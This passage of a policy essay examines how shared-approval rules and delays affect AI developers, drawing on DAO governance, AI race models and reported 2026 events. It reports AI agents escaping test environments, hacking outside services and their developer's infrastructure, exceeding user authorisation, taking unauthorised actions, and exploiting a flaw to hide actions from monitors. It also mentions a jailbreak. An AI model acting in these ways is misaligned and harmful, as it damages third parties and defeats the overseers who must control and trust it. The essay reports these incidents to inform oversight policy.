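Yet the delay also gave people time to find out that Proposal 63 would do damage. Compound needed a fast halt and a slower repair, but its rule delayed both by a week. A halt that its developers had designed and tested in advance might also have avoided harming the outside services. Shared approval had also failed to catch the fault in Proposal 62, which passed unanimously, and then it delayed the repair.

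### Acting before everyone agrees

By 2019, Compound had a "pause guardian" with limited emergency powers. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin (2019), it could immediately stop several functions, including new loans, but could not generally stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. Such limits make an emergency power harder to abuse, but they also restrict it to dangers that somebody foresaw. By Leshner's account, no such power covered the reward payments in 2021.

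Compound later put more effort into making its emergency powers usable. A group of signers could pause the protocol and cancel malicious proposals, though token holders had to renew the cancelling power periodically. *Formalizing the Community Multisig* (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, April 2025) proposed paying eight signers $1,500 a month each and testing regularly whether they could all sign quickly. AI keyholders would need similar arrangements, because an emergency power is of little use if its holders can't respond quickly. The keyholders would also need a way to prove who they are. In one case Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's.

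Keyholders can avoid even a short wait by approving some corrections in advance. A return to a version they have already approved is the easiest to allow, and restricting access should also qualify if essential services keep running. Compound's voters adopted a similar arrangement for routine changes. DoDAO's *Alternate Governance track for Market Updates* (2025) estimated that 70–90% of proposals only adjusted market settings, and that reviewing them cost over $300,000 a year although hardly anyone examined them thoroughly. Its faster track let a designated group make only these adjustments, with a timelock during which others could object and silence counted as consent.

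Approval after the event suits patches that are urgent but new. The developer applies the patch at once and tells the keyholders, who then have perhaps ten days to accept it or order its removal. The developer loses no time to a competitor, and users get the repair immediately. But removing a bad patch can't undo everything it did in the meantime, such as disclosing private data.

A more serious objection is that a developer could hide a new capability in a "fix". It might retrain a model to remove a security fault and also make it much better at finding security holes in other people's software. This could happen unintentionally too. Proposal 62 combined a repair with a new feature. OpenAI believes that several changes to GPT-4o, which had each looked beneficial alone, together helped to make it sycophantic, and it concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

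The danger is smallest for a rollback, which gives the developer nothing that the keyholders haven't already examined, although an old version may have old faults. A patch that only blocks certain outputs is also fairly safe. Retraining is harder to judge because it can change abilities unrelated to the fault. Keyholders would have to test the model for new abilities as well as for the repair, and compare it with the last version they fully approved. If they compared it only with the previous fix, ten fixes that each improved some dangerous ability by 3% would raise it by 34% in total, though each increase would look small.

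For these reasons, a retrained model should normally go through the full approval process, even when the developer calls it a correction. If the developer can roll back first, users need not be exposed to the fault during the wait. The delay then burdens the developer, which has to sell the older model until the keyholders agree.

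## What delay does to one developer's chances

How much a delay hurts a developer depends on the gain from finishing first. A one-week delay loses the race if the rivals are level and the first to finish takes everything, but it loses the developer a week of sales if customers buy whichever AI model is best at the moment. Formal models of AI races differ in their assumptions about the gain from finishing first, and those assumptions largely determine what each model implies about waiting for approval.

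### A race won by cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a less capable team can win by skipping precautions when μ is small.

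A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

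The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

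Knowing rivals' capability does harm because teams can then tell when the race is close. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of full precautions, while one that is a full point ahead takes all of them. This supports the idea that a developer with a large lead can accept a delay. It also suggests that outside evaluators could make a close race more dangerous by publishing exactly how close it is, though developers already learn much of this from using each other's products.

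In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team chooses its own safety level, but we can also use the model to work out what happens if an approval rule holds one team to full precautions and its rivals know this. Suppose μ = 1, e = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Without the rule, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so each has a 50% chance of winning but only a 25% chance of winning without a disaster. If the rule binds one team to s = 1, the other does best by raising its own safety to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to skip as many precautions to win. The bound team's chance of winning falls to 33%, but all its wins are safe, so its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 25% to 33%.

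With three teams, the two unbound teams still have to beat each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.33 to 0.48. The bound team's chance of winning falls from 33% to under 4%, and its chance of winning safely falls from 11% to the same figure. The chance of disaster falls in both races, from 50% to 12% with two teams and from 67% to 50% with three, but the bound team benefits only in the two-team race.

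These examples assume that approval makes a system completely safe, which no real keyholder could promise. They also use a low value of μ, which means that precautions slow a team down a lot relative to how much skill speeds it up. With μ = 3, all three teams would take full precautions without a rule, so the rule would not put the bound team at a disadvantage.

### When skipping safety pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W steps between developers. A developer that plays SAFE gives up some payoff at each step and moves at speed 1. One that plays UNSAFE gives up nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but it risks a disaster that would destroy everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p if it always plays UNSAFE. Developers also earn a little at every step, and the first to finish wins a large prize B, which is split if they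 tie.

In a short race, the prize B matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two safe developers each get B/2 on average. Two unsafe developers also share the prize, but they reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The safe pair therefore does better per unit of time if p > 1 − 1/s.

However, developers in the model copy whoever is earning more instead of choosing as a pair, and an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe development spreads only if it earns more in total against the two kinds of opponent than unsafe development does, which requires 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

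With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers are careful even without a rule, so adding one changes little. Between 33% and 78%, they all cut corners even though they would all earn more if nobody did, so a rule that binds them all makes them better off. Below 33%, such a rule makes them worse off. At a risk of 10%, for example, a pair of unsafe developers earns 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times as much per unit of time as a safe pair.

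The speed advantage can also come from approval delay. In the earlier example, stopping work during each review slowed the developer to 0.8 times its rival's speed, which gives the rival s = 1.25. Binding both developers would then raise their earnings if the risk of skipping approval were between 20% and 73%.

If the rule binds only one developer, that developer wins nothing at the end of the race. This assumes that the slower developer gets nothing whether its rival is 1% faster or three times as fast, and that the prize does not pass to the careful developer even if a disaster ruins the rival. Both assumptions exaggerate how much an approval delay would hurt a real company, since a rival that caused a serious accident would probably lose customers to its competitors.

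More competitors make the problem worse, as in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues consider. With five developers and s = 1.5, caution spreads only when the risk is above 94%, because a single reckless developer can beat all the careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that all developers are equally connected. In simulated networks where a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few, however, unsafe behaviour was much less common. Such networks may describe the AI industry better, although real companies need not imitate each other as the simulated ones do.

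In a long race, the earnings at each step matter more than the prize at the end, and regulation can also do harm by enforcing caution when developers as a group would earn more by taking risks. Some developers in the model start out careful and then copy whatever their rival did last. With the paper's usual costs and no chance of being caught, these developers have an advantage over reckless ones once the risk passes 25%, but developers as a group earn more by taking risks until it reaches 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when the risk is between those figures.

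But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. In an extension in their supplement, a disaster can also destroy a rival's earnings, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same, but harm to people outside the race is still not counted. The claim that regulation does harm at a 10% risk of disaster therefore means that it reduces developers' earnings. This measure may be reasonable for a product whose failure bankrupts its maker, but for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, it leaves out most of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent.

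### A race in which losers keep something

The newest of these models is also the one in which the losers receive the most. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each developer puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses. Slowing down gives safety research more time, and its discoveries make every later AI model less dangerous.

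If there is no catastrophe, each of the three developers keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. The prize is decided by what economists call a logit contest. A developer that finishes the takeoff in month T has a weight of e^(−κT), and its chance of the prize is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. Gan sets κ, the strength of the contest, at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of the prize.

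When three developers are level in the race, a month of delay lowers the delayed developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%. Its chance of winning the prize falls, which accounts for 2.5%, and it receives its money later, which accounts for the other 0.25%. The delay also makes its research less dangerous, but that research produces only a third of the industry's total danger, so a given percentage cut in its danger raises the developer's expected payoff by only a third as much. The developer will therefore accept the delay only if the danger of its own research falls by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

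Gan calls this figure the hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If H for the whole industry fell by 8.3 percentage points (0.083), the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

Under a common rule, all three developers finish together, so delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each month of delay lowers the value of the payoff by only 0.25%, because the payoff comes later. The delay is worth taking if it lowers the hazard by that much. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff stretches the takeoff from 18 to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. It nearly stops capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of compute. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

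The contest is a large part of why the developers hurry. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, they would take 55 months without any rule. Gan attributes between 39% and 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest, and the rest to each developer's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. The split depends on which of the two causes one removes first.

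Gan calculated how the other two developers would respond if only one slowed down, and how the total risk would change. The last column of this table adds the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Its research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, if it acts alone | Catastrophe, if all three are bound | Its chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
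| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In each case, a developer acting alone achieves less than a third of the risk reduction that a common rule would. At 0.06%, the developer arrives about four years after its rivals, and by the same formulas it loses about a fifth of its expected payoff. At 10%, it arrives about ten months after them and its chance of winning the prize drops a lot, but its expected payoff hardly changes because all three businesses are more likely to survive. So even a company that cares only about its own business can fall behind without being much worse off.

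### An approval delay in the contest

Gan does not study approval delays, so the figures below are calculated from the model rather than taken from the paper. If one of three evenly matched developers finishes d months late and the others keep to their plans, its chance of winning the prize is e^(−0.075d)/(e^(−0.075d) + 2). The last column gives the fall in that developer's expected stake, which is the business it keeps plus its share of the prize. This does not count later payment or any gain in safety.

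| Delay | Its chance of the prize | Each rival's chance | Expected stake lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 1 month | 31.7% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 28.5% | 35.7% | 7% |
| 6 months | 24.2% | 37.9% | 14% |
| 12 months | 16.9% | 41.6% | 25% |

A 12-month delay halves the developer's chance of winning the prize but reduces its stake by only a quarter, because it keeps its existing business whether or not it wins. Losses that large would matter to any board of directors, but a delay of a few weeks would be a minor setback.

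A developer's chances depend on how late it finishes the takeoff, and that delay may be longer or shorter than any single review. If the developer described earlier, with four-month cycles and one-month reviews, can keep working during the reviews, only the last one makes it late, and its chance of the prize is 31.7%. If it has to stop work each time, it finishes its last model a little under three months late and then waits another month for approval, which lowers its chance to about 27%. The stoppages add up to four months, but they delay the developer by less than that because its compute keeps growing while it waits. This would not hold if the delay also made investors less willing to pay for new chips.

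A delay can benefit a developer overall if it makes catastrophe sufficiently less likely. After also accounting for later payment, the developer breaks even on a 3-month delay if it lowers the industry's risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, and on a 12-month delay if it lowers the risk to about 66%. In the model, risk falls because safety research continues while capabilities work is paused. A developer whose safety researchers sat idle while it waited for a signature would suffer the losses from delay without reducing the risk.

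### How far to trust the figures

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* gives these numbers "for the sake of example", and its authors call themselves "highly uncertain" about both how fast and how dangerous a takeoff would be.

Nobody has measured the strength of the contest either. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore takes the 18 months of the racing case as an input and calculates the 69 months under a common rule. Choosing κ this way also assumes that developers hurry because of what a head start is worth. If they hurry for other reasons, such as believing that the danger is small, κ is too high and the table overstates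 how much delay hurts a developer's chances.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Gan also ran the calculation with a 25% chance instead of 75%. When catastrophe is less likely, a smaller prize is enough to make developers race at the same speed, so the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. That implies a κ of only about 0.01, and a 12-month delay then lowers the developer's chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 31%. Under this model, someone who thinks AI is less dangerous should also think that requiring approval hurts a developer's chances much less. This is awkward for opponents of shared approval, who often play down the danger and stress the harm from delay.

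The developer's chance of winning the prize also depends on the prize's assumed size, because the method can't determine the two separately. If the prize is smaller, the contest must be fiercer to explain the same speed. After a 12-month delay, the developer has an 8% chance of winning if the prize is worth B instead of 3B, and a 22% chance if it is worth 9B. The expected loss varies much less, from 19% to 27% of the developer's stake, so it is a better guide than the chance of winning.

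If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed research share a stable choice. With κ kept at 0.075, developers in such a short takeoff race as hard as the model allows.

The calculation also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. A developer that has finished a model but can't release it loses sales, while one that has to pause training can use the spare compute to serve customers with its existing models. The calculation therefore probably understates the harm to a developer from rules on release and overstates the harm from rules on training.

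Finally, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so none can speed up after learning that a rival is stuck in review. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets rivals observe each other and respond after a lag.

### When second place still pays

All of these models assume that being first is valuable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, describes where this advantage would come from. The first company to develop a technology may be able to protect it with patents or secrecy. Its customers may find it expensive to switch to another supplier. It can secure scarce resources, such as specialised chips, data or talented researchers, before its rivals need them. These advantages are larger if latecomers can't catch up quickly.

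Latecomers have advantages too. They can use the leader's research without paying for it, see which products customers want, and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite studies arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of being first, and acknowledge that AI may offer little first-mover advantage. In that case, developers would have less reason to skimp on safety, and an approval delay would harm them less. Their paper analyses the more pessimistic case, in which coming first is worth at least somewhat more than coming second.

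The models differ most on how much a developer gets for coming second. In the short race modelled by Han and colleagues, a careful developer that loses gets none of the prize. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the result depends on enmity (e). At e = 0.5, a team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own. In Gan's model, a developer that is certain to lose the prize still keeps half of the stake it had when all three developers were level. A company with loyal customers and several products looks more like Gan's developers, while a start-up that needs the world's best AI model to raise its next round of funding is closer to the careful developer in Han and colleagues' race.

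The effect of a delay also depends on whether the race ends. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of each other with no finish line. In such a race, a developer that keeps working through its one-month reviews is behind its rival for one month in every four. If customers can switch easily, it loses some sales that month and can win them back afterwards. If they sign three-year contracts with whoever has the best model at the time, and the rival times its sales campaign for that month, the developer could lose most of the market through the same delay.

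Askell and colleagues cite research which found that perpetual races tend to produce one entrenched leader. A small delay at every release could therefore do a developer more lasting harm than a single long one, if the extra revenue a rival earns during those delays lets it buy more compute and improve faster. But a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

Second place is worth least if progress comes in sudden jumps. One company might develop a system equivalent to many years of earlier progress and use it to undermine its competitors or seize resources before they could respond. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for such an endpoint speculative. If there is one, a short delay could decide the race, but only if it came just before the jump and a rival was close enough behind to take advantage.

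## What withheld models and paused training cost developers in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models off the market or training paused for weeks at a time. If delay makes a developer fall behind, both companies should have lost ground during these interruptions. A government order suspended Claude Fable 5, and the companies chose the other interruptions.

| Interruption | Dates in 2026 | Length | Who decided |
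|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 off the market | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | US Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | From late July | 2 weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | At most 39 days | OpenAI |
| Some of Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Summer, disclosed 31 August | Several weeks | Anthropic |
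| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved 28 September, successor out 17 November | 50 days | OpenAI |

### A model withdrawn by order

Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model for general use. Mythos 5, available only to selected customers, had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that this was the first time a government had caused general access to a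 model to be suspended.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique consisted mostly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. This account comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales from the suspension. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to turn the models to malicious ends, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

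In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's later filings for its stock-market flotation allow a rough estimate of the lost revenue. The company took in $11.56 billion from April to June and $16.96 billion from July to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At those rates, $127 million and $184 million a day, 18 days of company-wide sales came to between $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion. But Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. If, to use two invented fractions, a quarter of that business would have gone to the suspended models and half of those customers used an older Claude model instead, the loss was between $290 million and $410 million, or about 2.5% of the quarter's revenue. For comparison, *Anthropic's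 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the same filing that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

A loss of that size would not be detectable in the published totals. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the quarter that contained the suspension, or about 19% every 18 days, compounded.

Growth did slow to 47% in the quarter after Fable 5 came back, and the amount added fell from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Some customers may have left in June and never returned. However, Fable 5 was on sale for the whole of the slower quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the poor reception of several Claude Opus models, competition from OpenAI's new Astra model and Fable 5's rules on customer data. Anthropic keeps that data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it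 had admitted in June that the policy carried "real costs" with customers. The data policy, a permanent safeguard, may therefore have lost Anthropic more business than the temporary suspension did.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to buying computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and cited $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Neither expense is obviously connected to the suspension.

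By 30 September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. These figures show no sign of a mass departure, but nobody knows how many such customers there would have been without the suspension.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had little chance to take advantage of the suspension. It launched its GPT-5.6 models at about the same time, but the government asked it to limit the newest of them to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Bove judged that Anthropic returned to the same market position it had left. The result might have been different if OpenAI had been free to sell GPT-5.6 to everyone for those 18 days.

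The suspension could also have delayed Anthropic's stock-market debut, which was only days away by mid-November 2026. The forecasting site FutureSearch had lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, reasoning that regulators would want to examine the risk that the government could switch off the company's best product. The "material revenue losses" mentioned in Anthropic's prospectus referred to events in February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that actions similar to the June order might follow and could damage its reputation.

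### Training at a standstill

OpenAI's interruptions affected research more than sales. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

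It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This method trains a model by rewarding good results, and developers use it heavily in the later stages of training. On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, its next flagship, because early tests suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI delayed the largest planned run until 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model would be available soon.

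OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said that these measures were not a pause on all research, training or customer-facing products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the new security standards had still brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

It does give a figure for one of the new safeguards, the automated monitors that now watch the models during much of their training and testing. They use about 20% as much computing power as the work they watch. If the monitors and the work share a fixed stock of chips, the work runs at 1/1.2 = 83% of its former speed, the same as if it stopped for two weeks in every twelve. OpenAI monitored some of this work before July, so the added slowdown is smaller than that, but it continues after a pause ends.

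OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind that summer. It released Astra early in September, and thezvi thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI. But OpenAI had probably done much of Astra's training before July, and the training run it paused longest was for future versions. Any harm from the summer pause would therefore show up in later models, where it would be hard to separate from everything else that affects a model's quality.

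Anthropic was holding back too. It paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In its 31 August announcement, the company described the paused work as higher-risk training environments and said it had also halted external cyber evaluations. Because both companies were holding back at the same time, that summer's events provide little evidence of how much either would have lost by pausing alone.

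Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when nobody may overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement. He adds that, less flatteringly, the laboratories might have wanted to cut spending before going public or might have run out of computing capacity. He offers no evidence for either explanation, though a shortage of chips would have reduced what developers lost by pausing training.

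OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws in the software and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

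### A release that never came

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update to its flagship model. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

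OpenAI released GPT-6.1's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after that announcement. Customers waited less than 50 extra days, because OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and they got a later model. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI chose which benchmark to present at its own launch, so the result is weak evidence that it led, but a company that had fallen far behind would have had trouble finding a benchmark on which it beat its rival.

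OpenAI has postponed its IPO until 2027, so its revenue can't be checked against a prospectus as Anthropic's can. Bloomberg reported the postponement and a new funding round that would value the company at $1.25 trillion, but didn't connect either to the pauses. Investors evidently still considered OpenAI one of the most valuable companies in the world. They might have valued it more highly if it had never paused, or less highly if it had released GPT-6.1 and the model had attacked somebody's network.

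### How long anyone stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the abilities of AI models, found that the capability lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The gap between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 and the arrival of GPT-6.2 was almost exactly as long.

Suppose two developers take turns releasing the best model, seven weeks apart, so each leads half the time. If an approval rule delays every release from one of them by 9.2 days, as in the earlier example with three reviewers working in parallel, that developer leads only 41% of the time. A three-week delay lowers its share to 29%. With a seven-week delay, it never leads, because each of its models appears on the same day as a better one from its rival.

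These are large effects for such short delays. They matter most to a developer whose customers switch to the best model whenever the lead changes, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that many business customers do not. Its existing customers spent about nine times as much in the year to September as they had a year earlier, even though its best model was off the market for part of that time. More than half of its larger customers used both its platform for programmers and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A customer that has built its work around several of a company's products will probably stay even if a competitor has a better model for a few weeks.

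The lead changed hands seventeen times in about 28 months, which also means that losing it rarely put a developer out of contention. A delay of a few weeks affected who was ahead on a given day much more than who was still competing a year later.

Epoch's count is limited evidence about approval. It doesn't measure how big each lead was, and a change between two nearly equal models may not matter to customers. It also stops in June 2026, before most of the pauses, so it can't show whether they changed the pattern. The developers who took the lead back were free to release their models when they chose, and a developer that had to wait before every release might take it back less often.

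### Pauses that someone else can end

OpenAI alone decided when to end its September pause. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. If both organisations had been keyholders and had withheld consent until they published, the pause would have lasted 32 days instead of 11, and longer if they had insisted on checking the repairs first.

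The Fable 5 suspension is more like an approval rule, because Anthropic did not control when it began or ended. But Anthropic had to satisfy only one government, and that government still obtained concessions. According to Bove, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its new models to test before release and would assign teams of employees to deal with the government's concerns. Those commitments could delay many later releases, so they may eventually set Anthropic back more than the 18-day suspension did. Under a unanimous rule, every keyholder could make such demands, and a company with a finished model it wasn't allowed to sell would find them hard to refuse.

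OpenAI's record comes closest to showing the effect of repeated delays. In the 120 days from 20 July to 17 November, it stopped its main reinforcement learning for about 25 days. If all its other work had stopped too, it would have run at 79% of full speed, almost the same as the earlier example of a developer that waits a month for approval in every five-month cycle. OpenAI still released two flagship models in that time, but its other research continued, and four months is too short to see a gap that widens a little with every model.

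The companies appear to fear losing research time more than losing a few weeks of sales. Anthropic, which in February dropped its pledge to pause, told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. A prospectus has to list everything that might go wrong, so this is not a forecast. The Fable 5 suspension hardly tested the effect of slower research, because the order stopped sales of a finished model but did not forbid Anthropic to train the next one.

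All of this evidence comes from two very large companies with fast-growing sales. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could have survived a much longer suspension than a start-up with a single model could.

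## How much of a national lead delay would use up

A law that made every American developer wait for approval would not bind Chinese developers. Dario Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if they slowed by more. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

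How much delay a national lead allows depends on both its size and how fast China would progress if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that each month of American delay would use up less than a month of the lead, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones. According to ChinaTalk, many people assume instead that China would continue at about the same rate. If it did, each month of delay would use up a full month of the lead.

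### The size of the lead

Epoch AI measures the lead with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since 2023, Chinese models have reached a given score an average of seven months after American models did. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Comparisons between individual models are much less certain than the average. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, a little below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released five months earlier. But Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The low end is below the score of a small OpenAI model from January 2025, and the high end is above the score of a Google model from December 2025.

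Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's or a little lower. Researchers cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the gap at three to six months. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were four to seven months behind in cyber abilities. NDTV, which reported the finding in July 2026, put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025.

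The answer also depends on which ability is being compared. That same month, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the lead was gone because Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding. But Chris McGuire told CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, that a joint US–UK government assessment had put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber abilities. By November, Kimi K3's successor scored 47 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore give little weight to front-end coding results.

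Public release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. If an American company holds a model for three months before release and a Chinese company holds an equal one for one month, a seven-month gap between releases means the models were ready nine months apart. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to Epoch AI's figure for this reason, but calls it a personal estimate.

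The same bias would make an approval rule look more harmful than it was. If the rule held every American release for two more months and Chinese developers carried on as before, the measured lead would fall from seven months to five, even though the real distance between the laboratories had not changed.

### How much China gains by following

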